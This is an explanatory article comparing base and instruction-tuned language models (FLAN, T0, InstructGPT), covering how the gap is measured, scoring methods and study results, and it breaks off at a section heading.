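# How much better instruction-tuned language models follow instructions than base models, and how the gap changes with size and prompting

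## What is being compared and how the gap is measured

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first train the network on an enormous body of text, much of it web pages, to predict each token from those before it. This produces a base model. They then train the base model on instructions paired with good responses, and often also on people's judgements about which of several responses is best. Instruction tuning, in the broad sense, covers all of this second stage and produces a tuned model, such as the chat assistants most people have used.

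The second stage, instruction tuning, can take very little compute. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3, the OpenAI base model it was built on. Users still notice the difference between tuned and base models at once. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to find out how big that difference is when the prompt contains only an instruction, and where it comes from.

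### Why a base model may not answer

A base model writes by choosing a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating. Nothing in that procedure sets a request apart from any other sentence, and on the web the text after a request is often something other than a reply. Take an invented prompt, "Explain why leaves change colour in autumn." Three plausible continuations, also invented:

- "Explain why some trees keep their leaves all winter. Explain how a tree survives frost." (The prompt looks like a line from a worksheet.)
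- "Posted in Gardening. 6 replies. Sort by newest." (It looks like the title of a forum page.)
- "It's something I wonder about every year when the weather turns, and it always takes me back to the maple behind my grandmother's house, which..." (It looks like the start of somebody's blog.)

A sound explanation is a plausible continuation too, and a base model will sometimes produce one.

Real outputs look much like this. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. Given a piece of code and a question about the purpose of one list in it, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. The team chose these prompts to illustrate the problem but did not select among the outputs. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow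 instructions* (2022) that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were text on a random web page. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four typical failures: the model repeats the question, makes up extra questions, adds context around the question, or answers incoherently or unhelpfully.

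### Being able to do a task and doing it when told

GPT-3 answered the question about the code roughly half the time, so a low score on instructions can mean either that the model cannot do the task or that it can, but an instruction alone does not reliably get it to. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, illustrates this with a prompt that ends "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:". The most likely continuation is "Paris", so a base model gets it right without having learned to follow instructions. Asking for the same fact as a data record with one exact key and no other text is harder, because the model has to meet several constraints that pretraining never specifically rewarded.

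OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes tuning as something that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, mostly on the grounds that tuning used so little computing and data that it could teach only a limited amount that was new. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence. It tested how often two base models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, gave a higher probability to the right response for an instruction than to a good response for another instruction chosen at random. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after; for OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. But when the base models had to write responses, judges preferred them to their tuned versions only 2.4% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 4.7% for OLMo-7B. This probably means that a base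 model can match responses to instructions but gives even more probability to text that isn't a response. The matching test is fairly easy, though, since guessing scores 50%, and recognizing a good recipe among unrelated texts doesn't show that a model could write one.

Lin and colleagues compared the models' next-token predictions. They gave a base model the request and the opening of the tuned model's answer, and at 77.7% of positions the two models had the same most likely next token. The disagreements were largest in the first few tokens. The 77.7% figure describes agreement once a good answer is under way, but the base model has trouble starting one.

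### The gap as a number

A prompt is zero-shot if it holds the instruction and the input and no solved examples. It is few-shot if it also holds a few solved examples. Let T be the tuned model's zero-shot score on some test, out of 100, and B the zero-shot score of the base model it came from. The zero-shot gap is

G = T − B

Now suppose somebody finds a better prompt for the base model, with clearer wording or with examples in it, and the score rises to B*. The share of the gap closed is

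(B* − B) / (T − B)

A third quantity, error reduction, gives the fraction of the base model's mistakes that tuning removes:

(T − B) / (100 − B)

In an invented example, a base model scores 40% (B), the instruction-tuned model scores 70% (T), and the base model with a better prompt scores 60% (B*). The gap is 30 points, and the better prompt closes 20 of them, or two thirds. Tuning removes 30 of the base model's 60 points of error, or one half. If B were 65%, the same 30-point gain would remove 30/35 of the errors, about 86%, so raw points can mislead when tests differ in difficulty.

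The share closed is meaningless when the gap is close to zero or negative. With B = 40, T = 41 and B* = 43, it is 300%. If T is 38 instead, it is −150%, although the better prompt raises the base model's score by 3 points in both cases. A point or two of noise in T can flip the sign, so the ratio is only worth computing when the gap is clearly larger than the noise.

What counts as B can also vary. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested FLAN, an early tuned model, with written instructions. They gave its base model the prompts OpenAI had developed for GPT-3, because they judged an untuned model unsuited to natural instructions. Their published difference is therefore closer to T − B* than to T − B, and probably smaller than it would have been if the base model had received FLAN's instructions. The term "zero-shot" has also been used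 loosely. Wei and colleagues learned by email that GPT-3's "zero-shot" scores on two reading tests came from prompts containing solved examples from the same passage as the question.

### Four ways of scoring

**Rank classification** never lets the model write. The tester lists the permitted answers, computes how probable the model finds each one, and takes the most probable as its choice. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the score is

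log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Longer answers add more negative terms to the sum of log-probabilities, so testers often adjust for length. Testers still score options by token probability. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions with three options each, does this for open-weight models and uses written answers for closed models only because their token probabilities are not available.

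In rank classification, the tester supplies the possible answers, so a base model can't ramble, answer in the wrong form or run on after the answer, which are the failures a user would complain about. The score is therefore closer to a measure of whether the model can do the task than of whether it does the task when told. A gap between base and tuned models in what they write can nearly disappear under this method, as in the figures from Hewitt and colleagues. Rank classification can also underrate a model. Wei and colleagues point out that a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", so that the one wording on the list loses to "no".

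**Free-text scoring** compares what the model writes with a reference answer, either by exact match or by overlap in wording. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes both alongside the probability-based methods. Free-text scoring penalizes rambling and bad formatting but can't distinguish them from ignorance. If the correct answer is "Paris", a base model that writes "Paris" and then six more questions about capitals fails an exact match, as does one that writes "Lyon". The score therefore depends heavily on where the tester cuts the text off. Wei and colleagues put answers in curly brackets for two reading tests because it was otherwise unclear where an answer ended. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compared hand-judged free text with ranking and three other methods on multiple-choice questions, and found that the predictions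 were not robust to the choice of method. Gaps measured by ranking should therefore not be averaged with gaps measured on free text.

**Win rates** come from judges who see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The judges may be people, as with Ouyang and colleagues, whose labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, or they may be other language models. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes the use of model judges as common, usually with a correction so that a longer answer does not win on length alone. Judges can notice nearly everything that a user would, including a failure to stop, but a win rate combines it all into one number. A wrong answer, a curt answer and a right answer with junk after it can all lose. A win rate is also relative to the opponent, so 50% means parity and the figure changes when the opponent does. Error reduction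 has no meaning for it. The choice of prompts matters too. Ouyang and colleagues thought that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they ran a second comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

**Programs that check constraints** test whether an output follows the parts of an instruction that code can verify, such as a word limit or a forbidden word, so they need no judge. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses two such tests, IFEval with 25 types of constraint and the harder IFBench with 58, and uses a language model to judge instructions that code can't check. These programs detect clear violations very well but don't measure whether the output makes sense. Three hundred words of nonsense satisfy a 300-word minimum, and a rambling continuation can avoid a forbidden word by luck.

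Base models often have no score on such tests. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) lists their scores as "na" because they have no chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Leaving them out seems to have been a choice rather than a necessity, since *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* reports IFEval results for both base and tuned models.

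A tuned model can also earn part of its T by defaulting to a familiar task and paying little attention to the instruction. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) gave people and tuned models sentence pairs from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but with misleading instructions. One instruction was to judge whether the two sentences meant the same, and the study used pairs for which this task and inference had opposite answers. People followed that instruction and scored 0 on inference. T0++, a tuned model trained on many written tasks, scored 1, which means that it did inference anyway. GPT-4 did the same on this prompt, although across all the misleading prompts it came closer to the human pattern than the older models did.

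### The Turking Test

Before there were tuned models to compare with, Efrat and Levy (2020), in *The Turking Test*, tested whether an untuned model understands instructions. They used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 base model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had applied for access to GPT-3 but were still waiting.

Three of the tasks were real Mechanical Turk jobs, with instructions adapted from those given to the workers who built well-known datasets. The other tasks were far simpler.

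| Task | What GPT-2 had to write | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | From a photo's caption: one true, one possibly true and one false description | 0.4% |
| SQuAD | Questions that a given paragraph answers | 0.2% |
| NewsQA | Questions about a news story, from its highlights | 4.2% |
| Nouns | All the nouns in a sentence | 9.0% |
| Nouns with a condition | For example, only the plural nouns that start with a vowel | 3.5% |
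| nth word | The word at a given position in a sentence | 2.0% |
| nth character | The letter at a given position in a sentence | 1.3% |

Always writing "the" would have scored 6.4% on the nth-word task, and always writing "e" 13.8% on the nth-character task.

These scores are low despite generous marking. Efrat and Levy refined each instruction by hand to get the best performance they could from GPT-2. Because GPT-2 almost never stopped on its own, they accepted any output that began with a valid answer, and they also allowed introductory phrases. They tried two ways of choosing tokens, either always taking the most likely token or drawing at random from the more likely ones, and reported whichever worked better on each task.

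The errors are more informative than the scores. In 24% of the sampled NewsQA outputs, GPT-2 just added more highlights to the list. In 19% of the SNLI outputs, it wrote further instructions. Although the NewsQA instructions forbid "why" questions and most "how" questions, 49% of outputs contained at least one. On the nth-word and nth-character tasks, 46% and 59% of outputs, respectively, repeated the sentence or the prompt. Accuracy on all three turker jobs was zero without a closing line that cued a continuation, such as "Write questions about them:".

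It is less clear which of the two questions the test answers. Continuing the highlights is plainly a failure to follow the instruction. But GPT-2 may have been unable to pick out the nineteenth letter of a sentence under any prompt, because it processes text as tokens rather than letters. A few-shot version of the simple tasks could have settled this, but Efrat and Levy didn't run one. Their SNLI and NewsQA instructions did include a worked example, so those tasks weren't quite zero-shot. The test also included no tuned model, so it gives B but not T. Efrat and Levy thought that a larger model, or one trained on instructional language, might do better, but also that models might need grounding beyond text before they could follow instructions at all. Within a year, Wei and colleagues had tuned a model about ninety times the size of GPT-2 on written instructions, using only text.

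## Tuning on many tasks written as instructions: FLAN and T0

By 2021, researchers had built many datasets for tasks such as translation, summarization and sentiment analysis, with a correct answer for every item. Two teams working at the same time turned these datasets into instruction-tuning data by phrasing each item as a written request. One, at Google, made FLAN, and the other, an open research project called BigScience with about 600 members, made T0. Each team kept some types of task out of the tuning and tested the model on those. If a tuned model does well on a held-out task, it must have learned something more general than how to do the tasks it was tuned on.

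### FLAN's design

Wei and colleagues started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters. It was trained on 2.81 trillion tokens of web pages (some containing code), dialogue and Wikipedia. About 10% of this text was not in English.

They then collected 62 public datasets and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation or natural language inference. For each dataset they wrote ten templates by hand, most of them a single sentence describing the task in ordinary language. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a sentiment dataset could also supply requests to write a film review. During tuning, they put each item into a template picked at random from its dataset's ten.

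Classification prompts ended with the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers, which showed the model what wording counted as an answer.

The datasets differed greatly in size, so the team used at most 30,000 examples from each. Larger datasets were sampled more often, but only up to a size of 3,000 examples, so one with 30,000 was sampled no more often than one with 3,000. Tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the pretraining collection.

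Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning had included nothing from its cluster, a stricter rule than in some earlier work, which kept only the test dataset itself out of training. They therefore had to tune a separate model for each cluster they tested, so "FLAN" is a family of models. The model tested on inference, for example, was tuned without any inference data. Paraphrase data was left out too, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to judging whether one follows from the other.

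For each test they reported two scores. One is the mean over all the templates, which approximates the score with a typical instruction. The other is the score with the template that did best on development data, a set of labelled items separate from the test items.

### FLAN against GPT-3 and against its own base model

FLAN's best-known result is that it beat zero-shot GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets. That count uses the template that did best on development data. With the mean over templates, it falls to 18 or 19, depending on which of the paper's two slightly different sets of translation scores is used, so choosing the template made little difference to the count.

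But GPT-3 is a different model with different training data, and the difference between it and FLAN isn't the zero-shot gap. That requires LaMDA-PT. Bosma and Wei (2021), in *Introducing FLAN*, the announcement of the model, reported that it improved on zero-shot prompting in all but four of the 25 tasks. Going by the mean over templates, the paper's tables have FLAN ahead of LaMDA-PT on 20 of the 25. The size of the lead varies enormously:

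| Type of task | Test | LaMDA-PT | FLAN | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | French to English | 7.2 | 35.5 | 28.3 |
| Translation | English to Romanian | 3.5 | 16.7 | 13.2 |
| Questions from memory | TriviaQA | 21.9 | 66.5 | 44.6 |
| Questions from memory | Natural Questions | 3.2 | 18.6 | 15.4 |
| Questions from memory | ARC-easy | 76.4 | 79.5 | 3.1 |
| Reading comprehension | OpenbookQA | 41.8 | 77.4 | 35.6 |
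| Reading comprehension | BoolQ | 81.0 | 80.2 | −0.8 |
| Sentiment | SST-2 | 51.0 | 92.6 | 41.6 |
| Inference | CB | 42.9 | 64.1 | 21.2 |
| Inference | ANLI, round 1 | 39.6 | 47.7 | 8.1 |
| Inference | RTE | 73.3 | 78.3 | 5.0 |
| Text completion | StoryCloze | 79.5 | 92.2 | 12.7 |
| Text completion | COPA | 90.0 | 90.6 | 0.6 |
| Text completion | HellaSwag | 57.0 | 56.4 | −0.6 |
| Text completion | ReCoRD | 87.8 | 67.8 | −20.0 |

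All of these scores are zero-shot, and FLAN's are averages over templates. The translation scores are BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a human translation. The others are percentages of correct answers.

The tests differ even more in the share of the base model's mistakes that tuning removed, which was about 85% on SST-2, 61% on OpenbookQA and 57% on TriviaQA, but only 19% on RTE and 13% on ANLI. A tuned model can follow the instruction and still do poorly at the task. On ANLI, where guessing scores 33.3%, FLAN got fewer than half of the items right.

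Some of the largest gaps seem to come from the base model failing at tasks it was able to do. On SST-2, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, LaMDA-PT scored 51.0%, and guessing would score 50%. It scored 76.9% on IMDB, another set of film reviews, so it could evidently tell positive reviews from negative ones. On QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, it scored 34.9%, against 50% for guessing. A score that far below chance usually means that the prompt or the scoring is biasing the model towards the wrong answer.

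The tasks with long written answers show the same pattern. In CommonGen, the model must write a sentence using a few given concepts. LaMDA-PT scored 3.9 on a measure of word overlap with reference sentences, and FLAN scored 54.6. LaMDA-PT has 137 billion parameters, so its low score probably doesn't mean it was unable to write such sentences.

### Tasks where instructions add little

Wei and colleagues found that FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks. (Coreference means working out what a word such as "it" refers to.) These tasks are written as unfinished text. In HellaSwag, for example, the model has to pick the right ending for a passage from several options. Base models are already trained to predict how text continues, so Wei and colleagues concluded that instructions are largely redundant for these tasks and that instruction tuning doesn't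 help.

The count of three fits the published scores if the seven tasks are the ones that also have GPT-3 results: COPA, HellaSwag, PIQA, StoryCloze, Winogrande, WSC273 and ReCoRD. In that case, two of FLAN's three wins are by 0.6 points, which is less than the variation between templates, and only the 12.7-point gain on StoryCloze is clear. FLAN loses by a point or less on HellaSwag, Winogrande and WSC273, and by 20 points on ReCoRD.

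I would put the rule a little more loosely than they do, because neither half of it holds everywhere.

Tuning helped on StoryCloze, even though it is also a completion task. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage, so an instruction is far from redundant, but tuning made no difference because LaMDA-PT already scored 81.0%. The gap therefore depends on how far the base model falls short under its own prompt, and completion tasks are the clearest case where it hardly falls short.

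### What the gain depends on

Wei and colleagues ran more experiments to test which parts of the method mattered. In the first, they held out three task clusters (inference, answering questions from memory, and commonsense reasoning) and tuned on one to seven of the remaining clusters, starting with those that had the most datasets. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. Because they added the clusters in only one order, the experiment can't show which cluster helps most.

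In another experiment, they kept all seven clusters and varied the number of datasets per cluster and templates per dataset. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved average performance by almost 10%. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made hardly any difference, which surprised them because they had written ten to keep the model from overfitting to one wording.

The most informative experiment removed the instructions from the tuning data. In one version, the model saw only inputs and answers. An English sentence might be followed by its French translation with nothing to mark it as a translation task. In another version, a label came before the input, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". The last row of this table gives the untuned model's averages, worked out from its published scores on the same datasets:

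| Tuning prompts | Test prompts | Inference | Reading | Questions from memory | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Labels | Labels | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Labels | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| No tuning (LaMDA-PT) | GPT-3's prompts | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |

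Tuning on bare inputs and answers left the average about the same as no tuning. Tuning with a short label in place of the instruction raised it by about 8 points, and tuning with instructions raised it by about 17. So tuning with labels gives roughly half of FLAN's gain on these tests, and the other half seems to require tuning on actual instructions.

The split is approximate because the untuned model had different prompts from the others. The inference score of 60.2 is higher than FLAN's but also deserves little weight. It comes largely from a score of 83.9 on CB, whose validation set has only 56 examples, and FLAN also reached 83.9 there with its best template.

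### The unequal prompts

Wei and colleagues tested the base model, LaMDA-PT, with GPT-3's prompts and did not adapt them to it. Bosma and Wei illustrate how such prompts differ in style from FLAN's instructions. A base model might be asked to complete "The movie review 'best RomCom since Pretty Woman' is _" with "positive" or "negative". A FLAN instruction would be "Classify this movie review as positive or negative." Wei and colleagues also added the OPTIONS list to the end of FLAN's classification prompts.

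Write T(i) for the tuned model's score with an instruction, B(i) for the base model's score with the same instruction, and B(g) for the base model's score with GPT-3's prompt. The published difference then breaks down as

T(i) − B(g) = [T(i) − B(i)] − [B(g) − B(i)]

The first bracket is the effect of tuning when the prompt stays the same. The second is what the base model gains from GPT-3's prompt over the instruction. Wei and colleagues published only the left-hand side, so readers can't calculate either bracket from their results.

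The second bracket is probably positive on most tests, but prompts written for one model can work badly for another. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and LaMDA-PT scored 21.9% with the same style of prompt. When the prompts included solved examples, the two models were only 8 points apart. Much of FLAN's 44.6-point gain on TriviaQA may therefore reflect a poor zero-shot prompt for LaMDA-PT.

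Another of the team's experiments compared LaMDA-PT and FLAN on more equal terms. It used prompt tuning, which leaves the model fixed and trains a set of numerical inputs that take the place of a written prompt. Wei and colleagues did this for both models on eight datasets, again excluding everything in the test dataset's cluster from FLAN's instruction tuning. With 32 training examples per dataset, LaMDA-PT averaged 63.8 and FLAN 78.1. With the full training sets, the averages were 79.2 and 87.4.

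FLAN's advantage therefore doesn't come only from better prompts, although these scores are no longer zero-shot. On ReCoRD, FLAN's 20-point deficit disappeared after prompt tuning on 32 examples, with FLAN scoring 80.8 and LaMDA-PT 78.0. Instruction tuning had apparently not destroyed FLAN's ability to do the task, and the written instructions probably caused the deficit.

### T0 and its base model

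Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, gave the tuned and untuned models the same prompts. Their base model, T5+LM, has 11 billion parameters and an encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network processes the input and another generates the output. Google first trained it to fill in missing pieces of web text, on a trillion tokens, and then to continue text, on another 100 billion. It counts as a base model because nobody had tuned it to follow requests, but most of its training was not next-token prediction.

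The instructions came from an open call to researchers. Thirty-six contributors from 24 institutions wrote prompts for existing datasets. Their collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. Each prompt had to be grammatical and make sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task, and the organizers encouraged variety. For example, one prompt for spotting duplicate questions is written from the point of view of a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

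Sanh and colleagues tuned T0 on 39 of the datasets and held out four types of task: inference, coreference, sentence completion, and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). They chose inference partly because most people find it intuitive to judge whether one sentence entails another, even though they were never taught to do it.

T0's developers scored the models by rank classification and reported the median over all of a dataset's prompts. They chose not to pick the best prompt using labelled data, because that would leak information about the test into a supposedly zero-shot result. On 9 of the 11 held-out datasets, T0 matched or beat every version of GPT-3, including the largest, which is about sixteen times its size. GPT-3 had one published prompt per dataset, probably a well-chosen one, so comparing it with T0's median favours GPT-3,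 if anything.

The comparison with T5+LM answers the question about tuning more directly. The architecture, size, pretraining, prompts and scoring are all the same, so the difference is T(i) − B(i), the bracket missing from the FLAN results. T0 came out ahead on all 11 datasets, by 19 points on average. The next table sets those results beside FLAN's where both teams used the same dataset, with gaps taken before rounding:

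| Test | LaMDA-PT | FLAN | Gap | T5+LM | T0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 92.2 | 12.7 | 48.9 | 94.7 | 45.9 |
| CB | 42.9 | 64.1 | 21.2 | 33.9 | 78.6 | 44.6 |
| COPA | 90.0 | 90.6 | 0.6 | 55.0 | 90.8 | 35.8 |
| RTE | 73.3 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 51.8 | 81.2 | 29.4 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 39.6 | 47.7 | 8.1 | 32.9 | 44.7 | 11.9 |
| Winogrande | 68.3 | 67.3 | −1.0 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 9.8 |
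| ANLI, round 3 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 7.7 | 33.8 | 42.4 | 8.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 39.9 | 43.9 | 4.0 | 32.9 | 39.4 | 6.5 |
| HellaSwag | 57.0 | 56.4 | −0.6 | 27.7 | 33.7 | 5.9 |
| WiC (word senses) | – | – | – | 50.2 | 57.2 | 7.0 |
| WSC (T0's version) | – | – | – | 57.7 | 64.4 | 6.7 |

On the nine shared datasets, FLAN averages 65.3 and its base model 58.9, while T0 averages 62.9 and its base model 40.8. T0's gap is 22 points and FLAN's is 6, almost entirely because T0's base model started lower. The contrast is greatest on COPA, where both tuned models score about 91% but tuning appears to add nothing for FLAN and 36 points for T0.

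The prompts are surely part of the explanation. LaMDA-PT received COPA as text to complete, while T5+LM received it as instructions. Sanh and colleagues found that this kind of difference could have a large effect even on the tuned model. When they removed the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts, T0's median rose from 33.7% to 57.9%, level with FLAN. The same change made little difference on Winogrande.

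T5+LM is also weak at continuing text. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 6.2%, while a GPT-3 model of similar size had scored 72.5%. GPT-3's training data probably included many of the test passages, and its version of the test was easier, but those advantages seem unlikely to account for a 66-point difference. T5+LM scored close to chance on nearly all of the 11 datasets, so we can't tell whether it was unable to do the tasks or only failed to do them when instructed to. Unlike the FLAN experiment, the T0 experiment holds the prompt fixed, but the 19-point gap it found may not carry over to a stronger base model trained only on next-token prediction.

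Beyond the standard datasets, T0 also beat T5+LM on each of 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual and difficult tests contributed by researchers. The gains averaged 10.6 points and ranged from 0.5 on StrategyQA to 37.5 on a test of conceptual understanding. Four of them were under 2 points.

### How the two designs differ

Sanh and colleagues reported that T0 did better than FLAN on CB and RTE, about as well on StoryCloze and COPA, and worse on ANLI and Winogrande, though T0 has less than a tenth of FLAN's parameters. Their T0++ model, tuned on 55 datasets, also beat FLAN on COPA, but COPA was in its tuning data, so that result isn't zero-shot.

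The two teams separated held-out tasks from training tasks differently, which affects how to interpret T0's best results. Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase data from training before testing inference. Sanh and colleagues kept it, arguing that a paraphrase requires entailment in both directions while inference requires it in only one. They also noted that almost none of the entailment examples they checked in ANLI and RTE were paraphrases, and that earlier work had found that training on a paraphrase dataset first made a model worse at RTE. These are decent reasons, but T0's advantage over FLAN on CB and RTE still comes from a somewhat looser test of generalization. It is also unclear how well T0's inference results show that it was following instructions, since Webson and colleagues later found that T0++ did inference even when the prompt asked for something else.

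The two teams also disagree about how much prompt variety matters. T0's results improved as the number of prompts per dataset grew, while FLAN's barely changed. Sanh and colleagues suggest that T0's prompts varied more in length and style, so each one added more. Even so, a version tuned with one prompt per dataset achieved about 14 points of T0's 19-point gain.

Both teams report that adding datasets helps, but the T0 evidence is mixed. Sanh and colleagues write that going from 39 datasets to 49 raised the median score on all five held-out inference tests. But in their full table of results, the median fell on three of the five, including a drop from 81.2% to 65.0% on RTE. Going from 49 to 55 datasets raised the median on all five.

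The results for smaller models also differ. FLAN's method hurt performance on held-out tasks at 8 billion parameters, while T0's helped at 3 billion. Sanh and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the variety of their prompts, and T5+LM's fill-in-the-gap pretraining, which other work had found more effective than next-token prediction.

The amount of tuning is another possible explanation. The T0 experiments together used about 250 billion tokens over 270 hours of computing. One run of the main model took 27 hours, which suggests that T0 itself was tuned on about 25 billion tokens, around a hundred times as many as FLAN. Neither team varied the base model, the prompts and the amount of tuning separately, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

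## Tuning on human demonstrations and preferences: InstructGPT

Every item in the FLAN and T0 data came with a correct answer, but many requests to language models, such as for an advertisement or a list of story ideas, don't have one. OpenAI's InstructGPT instead learned from contractors, who wrote responses for it to imitate and then judged which of the models' own responses were best. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 this way at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Their best-known claim is that people preferred the output of the smallest InstructGPT model to that of the largest GPT-3.

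### The three training steps

Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who were using an earlier version of InstructGPT in the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. To train that earlier version, OpenAI had to ask its contractors to make up instructions, because customers rarely sent any to GPT-3. About 40 contractors, known as labelers, did the writing and judging.

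The first step was ordinary supervised training. Labelers wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written, and the team trained GPT-3 to predict those responses token by token. The responses were short, averaging 38 tokens for the labelers' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts.

For the second step, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. The team used the comparisons to train a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For each pair in which a labeler preferred response a to response b, training reduces

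−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in reward into a predicted probability that a labeler will prefer a. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The third step, reinforcement learning, needed no more human work. The model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, roughly eight times each. The reward model scored every answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize was

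r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model currently gives the response, and π₀(y | x) is the probability it gave before this step began. The second term penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point. Without it, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. The team set β to 0.02.

### GPT-3 with and without examples

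In the main test, labelers judged outputs on prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. When they directly compared the 175-billion-parameter models, they preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85 ± 3% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to give GPT-3 a fairer chance by putting the same few-shot prefix before every request. Two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted their two best prefixes. The team used the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on a separate set of prompts. InstructGPT won 71 ± 4% of comparisons with this version of GPT-3.

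Excluding ties, GPT-3's share of wins almost doubled, from 15% to 29%, with no change to the network. Some of its losses must therefore have come from not treating the prompt as a request, which a few examples can fix. An hour is also a short time to search for a prompt, so InstructGPT's 71% share probably overstates its advantage over GPT-3 with the best possible prompt.

These win rates don't show what share of the gap the few-shot examples closed. InstructGPT's lead over parity fell from 35 points to 21, a reduction of 40%, but the same calculation with the logarithm of the odds gives 48%, and there is no good reason to choose one over the other. More importantly, a win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning answer is. Suppose labelers gave every InstructGPT answer a 6 out of 7, every plain GPT-3 answer a 2, and every few-shot GPT-3 answer a 5. The examples would have closed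 three quarters of the gap in quality, yet InstructGPT would still win 100% of the time.

### GPT-3 tuned on FLAN and T0 data

Ouyang and colleagues also tuned the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on a million examples from the T0++ collection. They used reward model scores to choose the best version of each, which in both cases had trained on 896,000 examples. In most of the study's comparisons, they measured models against the 175B GPT-3 tuned on demonstrations alone, which they chose as the reference because it performed near the middle of the group.

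| 175B model | Win rate against the reference | InstructGPT's win rate against this model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | chart only | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3, few-shot | chart only | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0++ data | 26.8 ± 2% | 79 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data | 29.8 ± 2% | 78 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | 73.4 ± 2% | – |

On a 1–7 quality scale, labelers rated the GPT-3 versions tuned on FLAN and T0 above plain GPT-3 and about level with few-shot GPT-3. For these users' requests, tuning on nearly a million examples from public datasets therefore raised ratings about as much as adding the prompt from a one-hour contest.

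Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons why InstructGPT did better than models tuned on public datasets. First, researchers tend to build those datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, the inputs in public datasets are less varied than real users' requests. More training on the same data probably wouldn't have helped, since the FLAN version's reward-model score levelled off after 400,000 examples.

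InstructGPT had an advantage in this comparison because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, and its training optimized for the preferences of the same labelers who judged it. The comparison shows that the FLAN and T0 data were a poor match for the customers' requests, but not that human feedback would beat those datasets on the tasks they were built for.

The 73.4% compares InstructGPT with a model trained only on the demonstrations. Some of the gain may have come from training on prompts more like those in the test, rather than from learning preferences. Labelers wrote nearly nine tenths of the demonstration prompts, while all the prompts for reinforcement learning came from customers.

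### The 1.3B model against the 175B model

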